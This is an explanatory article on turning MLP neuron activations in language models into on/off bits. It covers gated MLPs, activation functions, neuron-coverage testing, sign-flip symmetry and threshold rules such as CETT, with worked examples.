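# Recording MLP neurons as on or off to describe a language model's internal state

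## What a neuron's on/off state is and why people record it

As a language model processes text, it computes a number for each MLP neuron, a unit inside one of the model's layers. This number can fall anywhere on a continuous range. Researchers reduce it to one bit by recording the neuron as on (1) or off (0), usually according to whether the number exceeds a fixed value. Even in a small model, a single sentence yields a few hundred thousand of these bits, and several recent studies use them to describe the model's state at a given point in a text.

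### Tokens, layers and the MLP block

A language model works on tokens, strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of *d* numbers that it learned in training. *d* is 768 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that researchers still like to study because it is small enough to analyze in detail.

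These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Keller and Eisenmann's illustration is the word "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" occurs earlier in the text. The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received:

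$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attention}(r), \qquad r'' = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(r')$$

So each token has one running sum, called the residual stream, that goes through the whole model from the first layer to the last. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token. The formulas above leave out normalisation steps, which rescale the vector. In *Breaking the Loop*, a study of models that get stuck repeating themselves, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) place these steps after each addition in their formulas, whereas GPT-2 and the Llama models normalise the input to each part.

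The MLP stretches its input to a longer vector, applies a simple function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to length *d*. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, gives the plain version that GPT-2 uses, with *f* standing here for the activation function:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, f(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The longer vector in the middle is the hidden layer, and its length *h* is 3,072 in GPT-2 Small. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. Neuron *j* has its own row of weights $w_j$ in the first matrix and its own column $v_j$ in the second. At a given token it computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ and then $a_j = f(z_j)$, which is the neuron activation. The output of the block is a weighted sum of the columns:

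$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_h v_h + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The columns are the same for every token, and only the activations change. If $a_j$ is zero, neuron *j* adds nothing to the residual stream at that token, so "off" is a sensible word for it.

Most recent open models have a gated MLP instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took gated linear units, which Dauphin and colleagues had introduced some years before, and put them in place of the first matrix and activation function:

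$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(f(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The three matrices are the gate, up and down projections, which *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls Gate-Proj, Up-Proj and Down-Proj. A neuron is still one coordinate of the hidden layer, but its activation is now the product of two numbers, the gate value and the up value. The gate value is the activation function applied to the output of the gate projection, and the up value is the output of the up projection. For example, a neuron with a gate value of 1.76 and an up value of 0.5 passes 0.88 to the down projection.

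A third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer of his test model from 3,072 to 2,048 neurons to keep the comparison fair. The gated versions still did better at filling in missing text. After full training, the held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 for the plain MLP with ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU, the gated MLP whose activation function is SiLU. Shazeer did not explain the gain, attributing it to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

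### What "off" means for ReLU, GELU and SiLU

Three activation functions matter here. ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) returns $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. SiLU (sigmoid linear unit), which Shazeer calls Swish, returns $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

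All three functions multiply the input by a factor between 0 and 1. ReLU's factor is either 0 or 1, depending on the input's sign. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives GELU by multiplying the input *z* by 1 with probability Φ(*z*) and by 0 otherwise, then taking the average result. GELU's factor is therefore Φ(*z*), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *z* increases, while ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1.

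| Input *z* | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

With ReLU, "off" is exact because every negative input gives zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the layer's output. With GELU, "off" is a good approximation for strongly negative inputs and a poorer one near zero, where the output dips to about −0.17. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) likewise notes that GELU converges to ReLU for large inputs of either sign but differs from it within a few units of zero. The approximation is worse for SiLU, whose output falls to about −0.28 and is still −0.015 at an input of −6, where GELU's is effectively zero.

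*Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, gives the approximation GELU(*z*) ≈ *z*σ(1.702*z*), which is SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.702 both horizontally and vertically. This is why SiLU has a deeper dip and a longer tail than GELU.

All three functions return a positive output for a positive input and never for a negative one, so testing whether the output is greater than zero would give the same bit for the same input whichever function the model used. The functions differ in how much a neuron marked 0 still adds to the sum.

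### From numbers to bits

To record neurons as on or off, a researcher runs a text through the model with hooks attached to the MLP blocks. Hooks are small pieces of code that copy out the hidden-layer values as the model computes them. The researcher then applies a rule that turns each value into a bit. Balogh, for example, counts a neuron in GPT-2 Small as on when its GELU output exceeds 0.1, so four neurons with activations of 1.80, −0.12, 0.03 and 0.60 at some token would become 1, 0, 0, 1. The researcher keeps the bits and discards the original values. The result is a binary tensor, a block of zeros and ones with one position for each layer, token and neuron, which Yu and colleagues call the activation state. For the six tokens of "The cat sat on the mat", GPT-2 Small gives 12 × 6 × 3,072 = 221,184 bits.

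One reason to record neurons as on or off is that the data takes up little space. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so storing one bit for each takes 4.6 kilobytes per token, compared with 74 kilobytes for the same activations as 16-bit numbers. For a long text or a large collection of texts, this difference determines how much a researcher can store.

Bits are also easy to compare. Yu and colleagues measure the similarity between the patterns at two tokens as the share of neurons in the same state, a number between 0 and 1 that is easy to interpret. Raw activations are harder to compare because a few neurons with very large values can dominate the distance between two vectors. Counting matching bits gives every neuron the same weight, which may or may not be desirable.

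The most ambitious reason to record neurons as on or off is to find rules that a person can read. Balogh starts from Claude Shannon's 1937 work on relays, electrical switches that engineers had until then analysed with the continuous mathematics of current. Shannon treated relays as either on or off, so that currents of 5 and 50 milliamperes both meant "on", and could then write their behaviour as logic. Balogh looks for similar logic in GPT-2 Small and finds, in its last layer, seven neurons that fire on most tokens and an eighth that seldom does. The eighth fires on 0.5% of tokens when all seven are on, and on 94.7% when none of them is. This pattern is close to an if–else statement and would be hard to spot in a table of decimals. Balogh accepts the analogy with relays only in part, because the size of the signal in an MLP also carries information.

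### Where the idea came from

The practice is older than today's language models and comes from software testing. Testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes, because a line that no test has run may contain an undetected bug. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because the same lines of code run for every input and the behaviour depends on learned weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried ten random inputs on each of fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware, and the ten inputs executed 100% of the code in every network.

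Their replacement was neuron coverage. Let *N* be the set of neurons, *T* the set of test inputs and *t* a threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one input:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{there is an } x \in T \text{ with } \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* uses "for all *x*", which would count a neuron only if every input switched it on. The paper's description of its experiments uses "at least one", as does the definition in *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing.) By this measure, with a threshold of 0.75 on rescaled outputs, the same ten inputs switched on between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues built a tool that altered inputs to switch on neurons that earlier tests had left off while also making similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors.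 One driving network steered left when given a photograph of a road but right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) thought a single threshold was too crude. In *DeepGauge*, they recorded each neuron's lowest and highest outputs over the training data and based three measures on that range. The first divides each range into *k* equal sections and counts how many the test inputs reach. The second counts how many upper and lower limits the neurons' outputs pass during testing, and the third counts only the upper limits passed. Two other measures use rank. One counts the neurons that are ever among the *k* most active in their layer, and the other counts the different combinations of such neurons across layers.

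Ma and colleagues computed all five measures on five image classifiers, first with ordinary test images and then with adversarial images added, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier. Coverage generally went up. On LeNet-4, a small network for handwritten digits, adding images from one attack raised the share of neurons pushed above their training maximum from 13.5% to 27.7%.

These increases may be partly due to the size of the test set. The added images doubled it, coverage cannot fall as a test set grows, and Ma and colleagues report no run with the same number of extra ordinary images. Size cannot explain everything, since 10,000 images from a subtler attack left the 13.5% unchanged. But it may explain most of the increase in the number of combinations. On the large classifier ResNet-50, 5,000 images produced 4,999 combinations and 10,000 produced at most 9,998, so nearly every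 image had its own combination.

They also computed the original neuron coverage at four thresholds from 0 to 0.75, and adding the adversarial images barely changed it. They attributed this to using the same threshold for every neuron, even though neurons differ widely in their usual output. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports that testers later came to doubt that raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal.

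Language-model researchers adopted the on/off value from neuron coverage but stopped pooling it across inputs. Neuron coverage records whether a neuron ever fired during a whole set of tests, but not which input made it fire. Yu and colleagues keep a separate pattern for each token, so they can check whether a model at its 900th token has returned to a pattern it was in at its 700th. They cite *DeepGauge* for the premise that such patterns capture a network's internal state and reflect "semantic structure".

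*DeepGauge* does not fully support that premise. Ma and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models, and the classifiers used ReLU, which can output exactly zero. They measured how coverage changed when they added adversarial images to the test set, which gives some evidence that neuron outputs differ between adversarial and original images. They did not compare the patterns for inputs with similar and different meanings. Their poor result for the single threshold does not refute the premise either, because two sets of images can switch on the same share of neurons overall even when the patterns for individual images differ a good deal.

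*DeepXplore* contains an experiment closer to what Yu and colleagues need. Pei and colleagues used a handwritten-digit classifier with 268 neurons, about 84 of which fired for a typical image. They took 200 pairs of images and counted the neurons that were on for both images in each pair. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. Two random sets of 84 neurons would share about 26, so even images of different digits overlapped far more than they would by chance, presumably because some neurons fire for almost any digit. The on/off pattern carried information about which digit an image showed, at least in a network with 268 neurons and ten digits to distinguish.

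## Choosing which number to test for each neuron

To record one bit per neuron, a researcher first has to choose which number to test, and the bit depends on that choice. In GPT-2 Small, each neuron has only its activation to test. Each neuron in a gated MLP also has a gate value and an up value. A neuron's effect on the text also depends on its output weights and on what later layers do with its output.

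The three neurons below are examples for the rest of this section. They come from a gated MLP with SiLU, and "gate input" means the output of the gate projection before SiLU.

| Neuron | Gate input | Up value | Gate value | Activation (gate × up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −3 | −0.25 | 0.74 |
| B | 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.003 |

### The gate value

The simplest test looks only at the gate value $g_j$ and calls the neuron on if it is positive:

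$$g_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\mathrm{gate}}_j \cdot x) > 0$$

*Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule. Its method searches for better answers by slightly altering the vector of the first answer token. To see what the alterations did inside a Llama model, the researchers generated 200 answers to one question and recorded which neurons had a positive gate value at the first five tokens. In nearly every layer, the share of such neurons was roughly 3–4% higher than with ordinary sampling.

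The rule takes little compute because it needs only one of the two input projections, and it fits the usual picture of a gate that opens or shuts. But what the neuron passes on also depends on its up value. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *ReLU² Wins*, a study of which neurons a model can skip to save computation, that a neuron with an up value of zero writes nothing, whatever its gate value. Under the gate rule, neuron A counts as off although it passes 0.74 to the down projection, and neuron C counts as on although it passes almost nothing.

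### The gate value times the up value

The obvious repair is to test the activation itself:

$$a_j = g_j \,(w^{\mathrm{up}}_j \cdot x)$$

This number scales the neuron's output column $v_j$, so it measures the neuron's contribution to the MLP's output at that token. It also seems to be a good unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, and needed about a hundred times fewer of these activations than coordinates of the MLP's output.

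Whether $a_j$ is positive depends on an arbitrary choice of sign in the weights, though. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of a neuron's up weights and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged. The activation and the output column both change sign, so their product stays the same. Neuron B could have had an activation of +2.64 in a model that produced exactly the same text. Training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so the two versions are equally likely. About half the activations in a large layer should therefore be positive at any token, whatever the model is doing.

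The bit still carries some information. The signs stay fixed after training, so a neuron that goes from positive to negative between two tokens has changed what it writes. But "on" and "off" are arbitrary names for the two directions.

The same argument applies to scale. Doubling a neuron's up weights and halving its output weights doubles its activation but leaves its output unchanged. A cut-off on the raw activation, such as 0.1, can therefore record one neuron as on and another as off even when their outputs are identical.

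### How much the neuron writes

Both problems go away if the test uses the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream:

$$m_j = |a_j|\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the output magnitude. They use "activation value" only for the gate value, and count a neuron as activated when its output magnitude exceeds a threshold. They wanted a definition that works for models without ReLU, where exact zeros are rare. In LLaMA-2 7B, most output magnitudes were small and a few were large. Dropping the smallest 70% lowered average performance on a set of benchmarks by only about 1%, while dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%.

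Switching off neurons with small outputs seems to reduce accuracy more in newer models. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, switched off the neurons with the smallest outputs and tested the models on questions about everyday physics. OPT-6.7B, an older ReLU model, lost less than 5% of its accuracy with more than 60% of its neurons off. Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a lot with fewer than 20% off. These results may differ from those of Zhang and colleagues partly because Song and colleagues describe a neuron's output as a single number, without the length of the output column. Even so, a neuron with a small output may be important, because output magnitude measures only how much the neuron writes, and later layers may depend heavily on a small amount.

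### The push towards the token produced

Some researchers care less about how much a neuron writes than about whether it helped produce the next token. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. If $u_y$ is its row for token *y*, the neuron's direct contribution to that token's score is

$$c_j(y) = a_j\,(u_y \cdot v_j)$$

apart from the final normalisation. The dot product is positive if the neuron's output column points towards the token and negative if it points away. Neuron B shows why both factors matter. With a negative activation and an output column that points away from the token, it raises the token's score.

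*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula in a new method, Neuron Agreement Decoding. The method samples many answers to a question and picks one by comparing the sets of neurons each answer activated. A neuron belongs to an answer's set if its contribution to at least one produced token exceeds a threshold. The formula comes from Cao and colleagues' work on a "model utility law". *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same kind of score for mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into several blocks and run only a few of them per token.

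As Chen and colleagues print it, the formula has no up value:

$$f_j(y) = g_j\,(u_y \cdot v_j)$$

This is a serious omission if their code matches the formula. Whenever the up value is negative, $f_j$ has the wrong sign, so a neuron that raises the token's score appears to lower it. $f_j$ also fails the sign-flip check. Flipping the signs of the up and output weights together reverses $v_j$ but leaves the gate value and the model's behaviour unchanged, so $f_j$ changes sign when it shouldn't. The full product $c_j$ doesn't have this problem. "Contribution" is therefore a misleading name for what the formula measures, though the sets might still be useful for comparing answers from one model, since any consistent function of the model's state might do for that.

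Two limits remain even with the up value restored. First, the bits depend on which token the model sampled. Chen and colleagues sampled with some randomness, so two answers could share the same text and internal state up to some point, then receive different bits because the next token differed. Second, a direct contribution leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) separates "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons and which a test of direct contribution can miss completely.

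### Attribution scores

Attribution scores try to include those indirect effects. The researcher picks an output *F*, such as the probability of the correct answer, and asks how much it depends on each neuron. The cheapest score multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which *F* changes as the activation changes:

$$\mathrm{GxO}_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

The gradient accounts for every path from the neuron to the output. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) interprets an attribution score of this kind as a first-order estimate of how far the target probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. A first-order estimate assumes that the slope at the current point stays constant, so it can be badly wrong when the output has levelled off. Suppose the probability is $\sigma(a)$, where $a$ is the neuron's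 activation, and $a = 3$. Setting the activation to zero would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, a fall of 0.45. But the slope at 3 is only about 0.045, so the estimated fall is $3 \times 0.045 \approx 0.14$.

Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope over *m* steps between zero and the actual activation:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = \frac{a_j}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F(k a_j/m)}{\partial a_j}$$

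With enough steps, the result approaches the true fall of 0.45. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses this formula with *F* as the log-probability of the whole answer. The score's sign separates neurons that support the answer from those that work against it.

Song and colleagues compared these scores for choosing which neurons to keep. On Phi-2, both GxO and integrated gradients preserved the model's answers better than output magnitude did, especially when few neurons stayed on. Both also did better than versions of GxO that ignored its sign. Integrated gradients take far more computation, since Song and colleagues cite a recommendation of more than 50 steps, while GxO needs one forward and one backward pass.

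Both scores measure neurons one at a time, which causes errors when a researcher switches off many at once. If two neurons supply the same information and the model needs only one of them, each can get a low score, but switching off both loses the information. Song and colleagues found that switching off some neurons changed the scores of the rest, more for MLP neurons than for attention heads. They added a correction to GxO for dependence between layers, and report that they could then switch off up to 70% of neurons with less than 5% loss of accuracy.

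That is good evidence that attribution finds the neurons that matter for an output, but it is less clearly a reason to use attribution to record a model's state. The score depends on a chosen target, so changing the target changes the bits even though the activations stay the same.

### The three neurons under each test

To apply the last few tests to neurons A, B and C, suppose that all three output columns have length 1 and that their dot products with the produced token's row are −0.2, −0.4 and 0.5, respectively. For B and C, suppose later layers make no difference, so the gradient of the token's score equals the dot product. For A, suppose later layers reverse the effect, so the gradient is +0.3. The cut-off for these tests is 0.1.

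| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value > 0 | off (−0.25) | on (1.76) | on (0.026) |
| Activation > 0 | on (0.74) | off (−2.64) | on (0.003) |
| Output magnitude > 0.1 | on (0.74) | on (2.64) | off (0.003) |
| Direct contribution > 0.1 | off (−0.15) | on (1.06) | off (0.001) |
| Direct contribution without the up value > 0.1 | off (0.05) | off (−0.70) | off (0.013) |
| Activation × gradient > 0.1 | on (0.22) | on (1.06) | off (0.001) |

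Six tests give five different sets of bits. Neuron C is easy to classify because any cut-off slightly above zero turns it off. Neuron B is harder because it writes more than the other two neurons combined, but no positive cut-off on its activation turns it on.

### The sign problem

Neurons like B are common. When a neuron's gate value is strongly positive and its up value is strongly negative, it subtracts its output column from the residual stream, which Gerstner and Schütze list among the basic properties of gated neurons. In one of their examples, a neuron's gate responds to "review" as a likely next token, and its up value responds to the prediction of a verb. If the model predicts a verb, the neuron writes "review" into the residual stream. If it doesn't, the neuron writes the opposite. Testing for a positive activation records the second case as off, the same as a silent neuron, while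 testing the gate value records both cases as on.

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and listed 23 neurons with meaningful roles. Thirteen of them are labeled for negative activation, close to the half expected from the sign-flip argument. A test for positive activations would have recorded most of the 23 as off.

Neuron A has a different problem because its gate value is negative. SiLU dips only slightly below zero, which is a reason to treat all negative gate inputs as off. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They looked for neurons whose gate inputs, collected over many tokens, had a distribution far from a bell curve, and called them Wasserstein neurons after the distance measure they used. In the top few percent of these neurons in each layer, they replaced every negative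 gate input with zero and left the positive ones unchanged.

Changing 2% of neurons in this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B required changing 5%. Changing random neurons did much less damage. Kong and colleagues had to change about 20% of the most ordinary neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral to match the effect of changing 1% of Wasserstein neurons.

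The two kinds of neuron also affected different abilities. Changing the Wasserstein neurons made all three models much worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, with the smallest drop in Qwen. Changing enough ordinary neurons to cause the same rise in perplexity largely preserved this ability. But on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension in Llama, changing the ordinary neurons raised errors by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the Wasserstein neurons.

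Every altered gate value was negative before the change and zero afterwards, so the gate-value test would record the neuron as off both times. The two runs would have identical bits in the first altered layer and could differ only in later layers, after the altered output had reached them. So negative gate values carry information that the model uses, much of it concentrated in a small group of neurons, and a one-bit record of the gate value loses it.

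A three-valued code would recover part of what is lost:

$$t_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a_j \lVert v_j \rVert > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } a_j \lVert v_j \rVert < -\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau$ = 0.1 and output columns of length 1, neurons A, B and C become +1, −1 and 0, which describes what they do fairly well. The code can be stored in two bits per neuron, still an eighth of the space that 16-bit numbers take. Arora and colleagues use similar labels. They drop neurons below an attribution cut-off and label the rest plus or minus.

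Comparing a neuron's value at two tokens makes sense, because its weights are the same at both. Because of the sign-flip argument, counting how many neurons in a layer are at +1 doesn't mean much, and neither does comparing the signs of neurons in two separately trained models. A similarity measure should probably give more weight to a change from +1 to −1 than to a change from +1 to 0, since the first reverses what the neuron writes.

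For the gate, three values may be too few. Kong and colleagues found that Wasserstein neurons map similar inputs to clearly different negative values, and a single "negative" label would merge these. If a researcher uses a three-value code for the gate, it should be based on the gate input, because applying SiLU removes part of the difference between negative values. For example, SiLU turns inputs of −0.8 and −1.9 into almost the same gate value, about −0.25.

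### What papers mean by an activated neuron

Most published work uses the terms "activated" or "active" neurons regardless of which number it tests. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), readers have to infer which number that is. The paper compares ordinary prompts with prompts that get the model to write out its reasoning.

| Work | Number tested | Activated if |
|---|---|---|
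| Balogh | GELU output in a plain MLP | above 0.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | gate value | above 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | activation function applied to one projection | above 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | output magnitude | above an adaptive threshold |
| Chen and colleagues | gate value × match between output column and produced token | above a threshold set at each token |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | contribution score of the same kind | in the top 1% of its layer |
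| Song and colleagues | activation × gradient, corrected | in the top fraction of its layer |

Yang and colleagues write their formula for a plain MLP, with one projection before the activation function, but apply it to Llama and Gemma models, which are gated. The formula could therefore refer to the gate value, to SiLU applied to the up projection, or to the whole product. Judging by their counts, they probably tested the gate value. On a set of multiple-choice maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B had about 820,000 activated neurons per token with ordinary prompts and 790,000 with written-out reasoning, or 36% and 34% of its roughly 2.3 million MLP neurons. By the sign-flip argument, testing either the product or the up projection should give about half. The gate value has no such symmetry, so its share can differ from half.

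These differences matter when results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues report that correct answers to maths problems activate fewer neurons than incorrect ones, while Zhu and colleagues report that a method that improves answers activates more. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of neurons with a positive gate value at the first five tokens. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of neurons that could count at each token and pooled them over the answer, so their total reflects how much the set of top-scoring neurons changed. An answer could easily have more positive gate values at its start and a steadier set of top-scoring neurons throughout.

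## Setting the threshold that separates on from off

After choosing which number to test, a researcher has to decide how large it must be for the neuron to count as on. Researchers use different rules for this, and in the same model, nearly every neuron may count as on under one rule and fewer than one in five hundred under another.

Most of this section uses the five neurons below as an example. They belong to a tiny MLP whose residual stream has two coordinates. All five activations are positive and all output columns have length 1, so each neuron's activation equals the length of the vector it adds.

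| Neuron | Vector it adds | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 |
| 5 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 |

The MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, (3.2, 2.1), which has length 3.83.

### Zero

Under the simplest rule, a neuron is on if its activation is above zero, so all five example neurons are on. In a plain ReLU model, the off neurons add nothing to the MLP's output, so leaving them out causes no error. The number of on neurons can vary from token to token.

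Researchers still use zero as the threshold. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) estimates how often a neuron fires in a language as the share of that language's tokens at which its activation exceeds zero. *BitSparse* (2026) counts exact zeros in two models that use squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and returns zero for the rest. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7% of activations were zero, so about 7% of neurons were on. The share hardly depended on the text, since the lowest of 256 batches still had 91.8% zeros. A much smaller model, with 162 million parameters, started training with about half its activations at zero, as expected with random weights, and soon reached 82%.

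For a smooth activation function, "not zero" and "above zero" are different tests. SiLU and GELU return exactly zero only when the input is zero, or so negative that the computer rounds the output to zero. Almost every neuron therefore passes the "not zero" test. Stanford's *CATS Blog*, which describes a 2024 method for speeding up models, reports that the share is nearly 99.9% for models like Llama and Mistral. A record with that many 1s would be almost the same for every text.

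Because SwiGLU is standard, this problem affects most current models. Its smooth function, SiLU, may bring little benefit. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SiLU had the same prediction error as ReLU and only slightly higher task accuracy.

The "above zero" test is more selective. Yang and colleagues counted about 35% of neurons as on in Llama 3.1 70B, probably by applying this test to the gate value. But with a smooth activation function, the test doesn't set the number of on neurons or the size of the error in advance, because the negative values it ignores can be large or small.

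A threshold of zero can be too low even for ReLU, because it counts an activation of 0.0001 as on, just like an activation of 5. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song et al., 2025) compared the zero threshold with a stricter rule in a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters. The stricter rule, explained in the section on error limits below, allowed perplexity to rise by 1% and counted 61% fewer neurons as on.

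Some of that 61% may arise because the two rules test different quantities. In the model's gated MLPs, the zero rule uses only the gate value, while the stricter rule uses the length of the vector the neuron adds, which also depends on the up value.

### A small fixed value

A researcher can exclude tiny activations by raising the threshold slightly above zero, as Balogh does with 0.1 in GPT-2 Small. GELU outputs 0.1 at an input of about 0.175, so the rule excludes only a narrow band of positive inputs. It also counts every negative output as off, including those with a magnitude above 0.1, which come from inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25.

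Testing the absolute value, $|a_j| > 0.1$, solves this problem. Luo and colleagues recommend absolute values for SiLU because its negative outputs are often too large to ignore, but they note that it is hard to choose one threshold for all layers. Typical activation sizes differ between layers, so a threshold that removes only negligible neurons in one layer may remove important ones in another. A fixed threshold also doesn't control how many neurons are on or how large the error is.

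One way round this is to set a threshold for each layer from a sample of text. Chua, Pan and Jain (2024), in *Post-Training Statistical Calibration for Higher Activation Sparsity*, write the rule as

$$\tau = \mathrm{Quantile}(|X_{\mathrm{calib}}|,\, s)$$

where $X_{\mathrm{calib}}$ holds the values from the sample and *s* is the share of values to switch off. With *s* = 0.3, the threshold is the value that 30% of the sample falls below. The method that Stanford describes sets its thresholds in the same way, using gate values from a sample of web text. With half the gate values set to zero, performance on eight evaluations fell by only about 1.5%.

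A percentile threshold fixes the average number of neurons that are on per token over the sample. The number can still vary from token to token, so a researcher can compare the counts.

### A limit on the error

Another approach starts from how much error is acceptable and works back to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced output magnitude as a test, proposed a measure called CETT, for cumulative errors of tail truncation. If $n_j = a_j v_j$ is the vector that neuron *j* adds, and *D* is the set of off neurons, then

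$$\mathrm{CETT} = \frac{\lVert \sum_{j \in D} n_j \rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert}, \qquad D = \{\, j : \lVert n_j \rVert < \varepsilon \,\}$$

The numerator is the length of everything the off neurons would have added together, and the denominator is the length of the full output. The result is the relative error from leaving the off neurons out. For the five example neurons, raising $\varepsilon$ gives these errors:

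| Neurons off | Sum of their vectors | CETT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.037 |
| 4 and 5 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.026 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.058 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | (0.2, 2.1) | 0.551 |

If the researcher accepts an error of up to 0.1, neurons 3, 4 and 5 can be off and neurons 1 and 2 stay on. The vectors of neurons 3, 4 and 5 partly cancel, which reduces the error. Their lengths add up to 0.68, but their sum has length 0.22.

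To apply the rule to a real model, a program searches for the $\varepsilon$ in each layer that gives the chosen CETT. Raising $\varepsilon$ can sometimes lower CETT. In the example, switching off neuron 4 as well as neuron 5 lowers the error. This contradicts Luo and colleagues' statement that CETT always rises with $\varepsilon$, which would make the search simple. Such reversals are probably small in a layer with thousands of neurons, but it's worth checking the error that the search reaches.

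The researcher still has to choose the CETT value. Luo and colleagues choose it by its effect on the model's predictions, in a procedure they call CETT-PPL-1%:

1. Start with a range for CETT from 0 to 1 and try the midpoint.
2. Find each layer's $\varepsilon$ for that CETT, run the model on validation text without the off neurons, and compute the perplexity.
3. If perplexity has risen by less than 1% compared with the full model, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
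4. Repeat until the range is very narrow.

The procedure fixes the error, measured as the rise in perplexity, and leaves the number of on neurons free.

Tests by Luo and colleagues give the 1% limit some support. They tried limits of 1%, 5% and 10% on ten models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, half with ReLU and half with SiLU. Average reading comprehension scores fell by 0.3, 2.2 and 3.6 points. Average commonsense reasoning scores never fell by more than 0.5 points, so 10% would have looked safe on those tasks alone.

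They also compared CETT with a top-k rule and with a fixed threshold shared by all layers. CETT gave the lowest perplexity for any given share of neurons switched off. However, CETT used output magnitude, while the other two rules used the absolute gate value. CETT's lower perplexity could therefore come from its error limit, from using output magnitude, or from both.

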